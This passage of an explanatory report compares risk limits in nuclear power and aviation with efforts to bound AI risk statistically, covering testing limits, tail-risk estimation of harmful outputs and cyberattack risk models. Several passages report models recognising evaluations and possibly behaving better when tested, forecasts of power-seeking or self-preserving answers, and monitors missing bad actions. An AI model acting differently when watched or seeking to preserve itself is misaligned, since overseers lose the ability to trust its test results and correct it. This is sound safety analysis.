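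The benchmark does affect individual plants in some ways. If the NRC wants existing plants to install something beyond what it considers adequate protection, it must show that the change would make them substantially safer and is worth the cost. Reducing the yearly chance of core damage by one in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. If an operator whose plant is above the benchmark uses a risk estimate to justify a change to its licence terms, the NRC expects the change not to increase the risk.

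The goals leave out some of the harms people fear from a nuclear plant. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. The goals also cover only deaths. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but in 2013 the NRC declined to develop a similar goal for property damage.

The goals exclude sabotage, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy them for AI. A terrorist's use of an AI model to build a weapon is much more like sabotage than equipment failure, and deliberate harm of this kind is one of the main reasons for having a limit.

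### Britain's upper and lower limits

Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets its limits for annual risk to members of the public at one in 10,000 and one in a million. HSE's general limits are the same, with the same ALARP zone between them.

For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the nuclear regulator has a separate upper limit of one in 100,000 a year and a lower limit of one in ten million. The upper limit is ten times stricter than the one for other major industrial sites, if one extends the Canvey Island criterion to 100 deaths. British inspectors use most of these figures as guides, and operators must by law make reasonable improvements even if their estimated risk is below the lower limit.

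One can't tell from the numbers alone whether the United States or Britain demands more of its nuclear plants. The American objective for prompt deaths is half the lower British limit for individuals, but the NRC's advisers understood its staff to regard the goals as aspirations that plants might not meet.

### The 2026 changes to American nuclear rules

The United States has moved closer to a compliance test. New licensing rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the older ones. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 combines a fixed requirement with a risk-based one. For accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, a person at the edge of the site must receive no more than 25 rem of radiation over two hours. For other accidents, the applicant must analyse the risks to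 the public and show that they meet certain objectives.

The provision's current text in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, gives no number for those objectives. It requires only that they be acceptable to the NRC. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, applicants propose their own measures and targets, and probabilistic risk assessment becomes central instead of complementary. The NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a draft guide issued in 2026, describes approaches its staff would accept.

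NRC staff had earlier wanted to make the health objectives one of several performance standards in the rule. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, objected that the added risk is too small to distinguish from normal variation in death rates. Suppose that 100,000 people live near a plant and about 200 of them die of cancer each year. An extra 0.1 per cent is one death every five years, while chance alone moves the yearly total by about 14. Even if the extra deaths occurred at a steady rate, detecting them would take around 20,000 years. A regulator can therefore calculate whether a plant meets the objective but can never observe it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed the proposal in the final rule.

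Part 53 also drops the older rules' fixed requirement that safety systems must still work if any single component fails. The NRC's *Part 53* argues that risk evaluations, defence in depth and monitoring can serve the same purpose. Applicants still can't rely on a single design feature or human action to deal with the less likely accidents.

The older rules are changing as well, after the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations and speed up licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal in July. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data from government reactor programmes, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026). None of these changes is old enough to have a safety record.

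### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators limit how often each dangerous failure may occur. They call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and allow it at most once in a billion flight-hours.

Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed system failures to cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each.

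The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. If a type of airliner flies ten million hours a year in total, the limit allows each kind of failure about once a century. The implied limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times higher.

Less serious failures have laxer limits. The table also shows how many objectives the current version of DO-178, the industry's software standard, requires developers to meet for software whose failure could have these effects.

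| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| Minor | Slight extra work or inconvenience | 10⁻³ | 26 |

Engineers divide each limit among the components that could cause the failure. Suppose pilots lose control if either the hydraulics or the flight computers fail completely. The probabilities of alternative causes add up, so the designer might allot half of the limit, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, to each. If the aircraft has two independent hydraulic systems and each has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the hydraulics' share. The manufacturer only has to show that each hydraulic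 system fails less than once in 50,000 hours, which it can do with tests and maintenance records.

This works only if the two systems are independent. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

### Why software has no failure rate

Software doesn't fit into this calculation. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming error is there from the first flight and causes trouble whenever conditions trigger it. A second computer running the same program doesn't help, because it will produce the same error at the same moment.

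DO-178 therefore prescribes how carefully developers must work instead of setting a failure probability for software. A companion guideline, ARP 4754, covers the earlier step of deciding how serious the failure of each function would be. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also test that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. For many of DO-178's objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work.

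Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. This is a good record, but it doesn't include crashes in which the software followed its specification exactly. The Airbus in Warsaw ran off the runway in this way, and the same problem destroyed two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft.

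### Copying the aviation figure for AI

Levy and Perl use aviation as their model for regulating AI. They want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Developers would then estimate the failure rate statistically from many slightly altered inputs. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system for cars, for which failure is easy to define.

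Levy and Perl's proposal goes further than aviation regulation, which never required anyone to show statistically that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. An AI model is also much harder to certify than flight software. Developers can't trace its behaviour back to written requirements because it learned that behaviour from data, and it has no components with known failure rates, so neither of the methods behind aviation's limit works for it without major changes. Levy and Perl's method also has the same gap as the nuclear safety goals, because it measures only accidental failures and excludes deliberate attacks.

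Even a developer who could measure the failure rate would have to decide what corresponds to a flight-hour. An AI system that runs all year with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one in 114,000 chance of a catastrophic failure that year. That may be tolerable for one system that can kill at most a few hundred people. But a company may run a million copies of a model at once, which together would have about nine catastrophic failures a year. If any of those failures could cause human extinction, the aviation figure would be far too lax.

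### The Space Shuttle and the 737 MAX

A numerical limit depends on an accurate estimate of the risk, and organisations that want to go ahead can get that estimate badly wrong. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. When Feynman investigated the Challenger disaster, he pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

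NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22 per cent by the engineers' estimate and 0.025 per cent by the managers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one every 68 missions.

Feynman found that the engineers had better reasons for their estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. He thought special care might reduce this to below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. A NASA document, by contrast, argued that the probability of success had to be very close to one because the shuttle carried people, although the need for safety was not evidence that the shuttle was safe.

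Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX was less obvious. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was pointing too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. It therefore classed a false activation in normal flight as only a "major" failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight-hour.

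If pilots can't correct an MCAS failure, it counts as catastrophic, and the limit is 10,000 times stricter than if they can. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. That classification would also have ruled out the design, because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and the rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Even a perfect estimate of how often the sensor fails would not have helped, because Boeing would have compared it with the wrong limit.

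False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews had to deal with several alarms at once, and both planes, which were 737 MAXs, crashed. The 737 MAX had made about half a million flights by then. Even if those flights averaged three hours, that is more than one crash per million flight hours, over a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

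The second crash followed another calculation that depended on how pilots would respond. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would now respond correctly because it had told them what to do. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened about three months after the estimate.

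A regulator who relied on risk estimates for AI would have to make similar assumptions, for example about whether staff will notice that an AI agent is misbehaving and stop it in time. Boeing misjudged how quickly pilots would react, even though pilots train for emergencies in simulators.

### Fixed requirements in five industries

Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries manage risk. They conclude that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements, which a system must meet no matter how unlikely a problem is.

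| Industry | Fixed requirements | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a list of severe accidents, such as the break of a large cooling pipe | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of each hazard by likelihood and severity |
| Finance | Banks must pass stress tests, such as a severe recession | The main method, used to estimate losses |
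| Cybersecurity | Scores for known weaknesses that largely ignore how likely an attack is | Estimates of expected losses, especially for insurers |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The pattern is clear in nuclear power, aviation and finance but weaker in software security and submarine safety. Scoring a software weakness doesn't require anyone to fix it. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't use probabilities for certification because nobody can verify them. It requires facts that someone has observed, measured or tested, and withholds certification without them, even if the work was done well.

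The Navy lost 16 submarines in non-combat accidents between 1915 and 1963, and started SUBSAFE after the last of these, the sinking of the Thresher. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy achieved this without a risk limit, although SUBSAFE's task is much narrower than preventing every kind of AI catastrophe.

Fixed requirements can also fail, when the list of accidents a plant must withstand omits the one that happens. The Fukushima plant had to withstand a tsunami of a certain height, which its operator, TEPCO, had last set at about six metres. The wave in 2011 was about 14 metres high. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach nearly 16 metres, but it postponed countermeasures while it studied the matter further.

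Touzet and colleagues want to use both approaches for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove such harms can't happen. But they accept that nobody can prove this for current AI models. Researchers don't know enough about how the models work, can't list all the possible accidents in advance and can't safely test whether a model would escape human control. Nuclear engineers show that a plant survives a specified accident under specified assumptions, which doesn't reduce the probability of harm to zero either.

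### How much credit the number deserves

The effect of risk limits is hard to isolate because nobody has run an experiment in which some countries had them and others didn't. For American nuclear power, the timing suggests the safety goals played a small part in making plants safe. In 1990 the NRC reviewed risk assessments for a sample of plants and found they were already safer than the health objectives required. Engineers had designed those plants before the goals existed, under rules that didn't mention a probability of meltdown. The NRC wondered whether those rules were too conservative.

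Risk estimation deserves more credit than the limits. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident at its plant, and to fix them if necessary. It didn't require a probabilistic assessment, but most operators did one. Such an assessment can make a plant safer even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten, because the engineers still learn which pump or procedure matters most.

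In aviation, the limit directly affects design. A manufacturer can't get close to 10⁻⁹ with a single hydraulic system, so it has to install several. But by the regulators' reasoning, the limit covers only the tenth of serious accidents that the aircraft's systems caused. Most of the improvement in flight safety must have come from other sources, such as better pilot training, systems that warn of mountains and other aircraft, and the investigation of every major crash.

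These precedents give moderate support to using a risk limit as a check on simpler rules, which is how the NRC has mostly used its goals. They give much less support to Russell's compliance test. Aviation comes closest to that test, but aircraft manufacturers understand their designs and can build up their estimates from parts they have tested separately. Even with these advantages, they rely on careful development instead of a probability for the component that most resembles an AI model.

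## Whether testing can show that a risk is low enough

Aviation regulators don't set a failure probability for flight software because no practical amount of testing could confirm it. The same problem applies to proving by testing that an AI system is below a risk limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) if p is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, which is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time.

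By the same rule, the amount of testing a limit requires is three divided by the limit. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. The table compares this requirement with those for other claims, assuming that the cars drive day and night at 25 miles an hour and that the aircraft never stop flying.

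| Claim | Failure-free record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do (77 reported injuries per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
| Self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers do | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 340 years with 1,000 aircraft |
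| The chance of extinction from AI is below Russell's one in 100 million a year | 300 million years | 300 million years, since there is only one Earth |

These are minimum figures, because they assume that the cars kill no one during the test. If the cars killed one person, the company would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, it would have to wait for about 96 deaths. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with 100 cars, and safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

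### A million years of testing

Engineers knew about this problem long before self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 of them at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

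Developers normally fix a program when it fails, so Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether a record of successive fixes could replace some of the testing. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 bugs had been fixed. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

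Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, they would very rarely all fail together, and testers would need to check only each version's own, much higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that separately written versions helped in experiments, but much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the others. AI companies face the same problem when they use one model to monitor another. A monitor that misses one bad action in 1,000 on average may miss a much larger share of the actions that the first model failed to recognise as bad.

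### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester should expect after a period without failures. Suppose the tester begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and considers every value equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), and its average over all the plausible values is

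P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50 per cent chance of working for another 1,000, a 9 per cent chance of working for another 10,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of working for another million. A system must work for a billion hours before it has a 50 per cent chance of working for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust a design. So they also calculated how much trust a tester would need before the test. In their example, a system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. The tester can conclude that the system meets this requirement only if they already believed it had about a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50 per cent, so the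 tester had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

A developer's record with earlier products is also weak evidence that the next one's risk is low enough. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose first ten models were all safe enough, that is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that the next one isn't. This estimate favours AI companies, because it assumes that somebody has confirmed that the first ten models met the limit, and the absence of a catastrophe isn't enough to confirm that.

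Regulators and standards bodies have mostly accepted these results. According to a draft of DO-178 quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no available method for estimating software errors gives results that deserve enough confidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In a 1991 draft guide, British nuclear inspectors would not accept any claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, so designers had to add separate safety systems that didn't depend on the software.

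### What billions of interactions can show

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers because language models answer billions of queries a day and developers can test many copies at once without endangering passengers. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, engineers can check a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours in about 16 months. An AI system that approves one large loan a day might qualify, if somebody can check each decision just as quickly.

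So developers can measure a very small failure rate per interaction. For example, if a model gives three billion answers without revealing how to make a nerve agent, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model reveals this less than once in a billion answers to similar queries.

However, a model that gives a billion answers a day would still reveal the recipe about once a day at that rate. If the developer wants to show that it should expect no more than one such answer in a century, the rule of three requires a test with three centuries' worth of answers. More users don't make this easier, because each additional query is another chance to fail and requires three more test queries.

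The method also works only for failures that a tester can provoke safely and recognise. Nobody can run a billion trials of an AI system escaping human control and count how many end in disaster. A billion ordinary conversations would not be a substitute. All copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so if some unusual situation makes one copy dangerous, it probably makes the others dangerous too, and conversations that never include that situation don't test it. Testing can therefore estimate the probability of some steps towards a catastrophe, such as a model giving dangerous instructions, but a developer needs a risk model to estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself.

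### How often safe models give harmful answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random. Most safety tests ask each question only once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, once each and then 10,000 times each. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

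| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The one-try test used the model's most likely answer at each step, while the repeated test used random sampling, so the columns differ in method as well as number of tries. Still, a developer who relied on the first column would badly underestimate how many requests can produce a harmful answer.

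Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. In 500 samples, the researchers would see about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. If they had sampled the original model 500 times, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

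The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 samples are too few to check estimates much below one in 10,000, and some of the reported estimates are far smaller. The method could also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. It needs access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model without the company's help. It also relies on another model to classify answers as harmful. The experiments didn't cover long conversations or models that reason before they answer.

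### Forecasting the worst query

Even a perfect estimate for each test question leaves out the questions nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst question would be among many more questions than a tester can try. Their study, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, was led by researchers at Anthropic.

The researchers start from the probability p that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour. As the number of questions grows, the highest p rises in a fairly regular way, and each tenfold increase in questions multiplies −ln p for the worst question by roughly the same factor. Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst of 100 questions produces the behaviour one time in a million and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, the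 worst of 10,000 questions will produce the behaviour about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest-scoring questions, on a scale where this pattern is linear, and extended it.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making it. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to predict the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all of the questions, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

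Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from up to 500,000 questions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that a company might give a model and forecast the worst-case probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by only five percentage points on average.

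Most of the forecasts about dangerous substances concerned the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence containing the instructions. The researchers could calculate this probability without sampling any answers, but a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled answers and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst question would produce the key word in more than half of its answers.

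A compliance test may still be possible if forecasts are wrong by a factor of 50. A developer whose forecast was a million times below the limit would have a good case that it complied, at least for the behaviour it tested. But the experiments extended the trend by at most a factor of 1,000, and a developer that tests 1,000 questions and expects a billion would have to extend it by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their method would still work, because a million is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has checked this, and the trend could break down when the questions become unusual enough.

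Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecasting with their own estimates. They used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the risk from the worst of the rest, and found the predictions reliable. The rest were only a little more than twice as many as the questions used, so the result mainly shows that the two methods work together.

### When the test doesn't resemble use

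All of these methods assume that test questions are drawn from the same distribution as real questions. That may be roughly true for ordinary users, but it isn't for attackers, who keep searching until they find something that works. The average failure rate therefore matters less to them than the failure rate of the best attack they can find.

The rule of three also helps an attacker. If a question produces a dangerous answer one time in 10,000, somebody who asks it 30,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting one. The attacker would still need to find that answer among thousands of refusals, and the company could notice and block the account. But rewording the question may be much quicker. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because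 of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first rate is too low to check, but ordinary sampling can easily detect the second.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in the fixed program except to run it for a long time again. AI companies change their models often, and each change to the training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to alter. If a company updates a model every month, it never collects more than a month of experience with any version.

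Models may also recognise tests, which matters if it changes how they behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a choice the model made. For three earlier models the share was 32 to 36 per cent. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or of whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

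This could undermine statistical conclusions drawn from a clean test record. Suppose a model passes a million tests but recognises nine in ten of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100,000 tests are then evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from three in a million to three in 100,000. If it recognises all of them, a million clean tests give no bound. A tester who doesn't know how recognition affects behaviour can't tell which case applies, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Monitoring the model in use could reveal what the tests missed, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

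### A certificate for a failure rate

The scheme that Levy and Perl modelled on aviation would make statistical testing a compliance test. Once an authority has set the acceptable failure probability, a tool called RoMA checks whether the system meets it, in four steps. For a car's automatic braking system, they would look like this:

1. Take a photograph in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
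2. Make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise.
3. Record how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, rescale them if they don't, and use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.

An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs and averages the results. Because the tool fits a curve, it can estimate the rate of failures that never happened in the test. It doesn't require access to the system's inner workings, so a regulator could run it without the company's code and rerun it after every update.

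Levy and Perl compared the tool's estimates with exact results in two settings. For 300-neuron networks used to avoid aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. For language models given text with typing errors, the tool estimated that 94.44 and 93.94 per cent of the altered texts would leave the answer unchanged, and the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84 per cent. But the scores in the language tests often didn't follow a bell curve, and the method gives no formal guarantee when they don't.

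A tool accurate to within 1 per cent can distinguish a failure rate of 6 per cent from one of 10 per cent. But it provides no evidence about rates near one in a billion, which depend on the extreme end of the curve. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion failure lies about six standard deviations from the average. If the true spread is 10 per cent wider than the tool's estimate, the true failure rate is about 25 times higher than one in a billion.

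The braking system is only a proof of concept. Levy and Perl set its limit at 10⁻⁹ per hour and describe how a developer would divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, but they don't report a measured failure rate for a real system. The limit is also per hour, while the tool measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

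Even for 10⁻⁹ per image, the scheme needs an impossible number of samples. To allow for chance, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 99 per cent confidence, this has to equal 0.01, so

n = ln 100 / (2t²).

With a margin t of 10⁻⁹, the sample size n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl mention that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result.

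The rule for failure-free trials requires far fewer trials. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes ln 100, or 4.6, so the developer needs 4.6 × 10⁹ trials without a failure, which takes 77 minutes at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires many more because it has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near 50 per cent, where results vary most by chance. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and might force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

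A regulator could therefore fix this part of the scheme by using the simpler rule. But the 4.6 billion trials would have to be independent samples of what the system meets on the road, so a billion altered copies of the same few thousand photographs wouldn't count. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow set of conditions in which the system fails badly, and that the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the range the authority chose.

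For a braking system, the authority can at least describe that range and say what counts as a failure, but a general-purpose model accepts any text. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. An authority could therefore certify such a model only for a defined task, such as answering questions about a company's products. Khlaaf and West see this limitation in any safety assessment.

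## Whether risk models can supply the estimate

Tests cover only some of the steps towards a catastrophe, so estimates of the whole sequence have to come from risk models. Researchers have published risk models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and a method for assessing loss of control. In the published estimates, the top of the likely range is often about a hundred times the bottom.

### Three ways to map an attack

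Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital for ransom. They have to break into the hospital's network, spread through it without setting off an alarm, and lock the patient records. Each step succeeds one time in ten (an invented figure).

Analysts can map this attack with the two kinds of diagram from the Reactor Safety Study. One of them, the event tree, starts with the attempt and branches at each step into success or failure. The hospital loses its records only if all three steps succeed, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The other branches can matter too, since criminals who spread through the network but fail to lock the records may still steal them.

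To build a fault tree, analysts start with the locked records and work back to the possible causes. They multiply the probabilities of causes that must all occur. For alternative causes, they add the probabilities and subtract the overlap. If the criminals have a 5 per cent chance of getting in with a stolen password and an independent 5 per cent chance through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05, or 9.75 per cent.

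Both calculations treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models do the same, although the assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the hospital's attackers have an AI model with expert hacking skills. If they do, each step succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and otherwise only 5 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still one in ten, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. But the chance that all three succeed is now

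0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017,

or about one in 60. By assuming independence, the analysts underestimated the risk by a factor of 17.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that includes such connections. Each uncertain quantity has its own point, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table at each point gives the probabilities for every combination of causes. In the hospital example, arrows would run from the AI model's skill to all three steps. Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates. If they learn that the criminals have broken in, the chance that the criminals have an expert AI model rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the chance that they will spread rises from 10 to about 33 per cent.

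But a network needs many more estimates. Five quantities have ten possible pairwise connections, and ten have 45. The probability tables grow even faster, since a step with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent defenders who respond to an attack and attackers who then change their method.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

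In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose attacks that have been common or are realistic, and that AI could make worse.

| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Tricking a firm into paying an invoice to the wrong account |
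| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| A leading cyber institution | Sabotage of small infrastructure; sabotage of large infrastructure |
| One of the most capable states | Espionage |

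The estimated annual damage from each kind of attack is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on small firms, carried out without AI, this is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

Some of these inputs are rough. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200 because it put more weight on the first. The team checked part of the result against real data by scaling up the ransom payments in its model to cover all ransomware criminals. This gave about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the rest is what victims spend on recovery.

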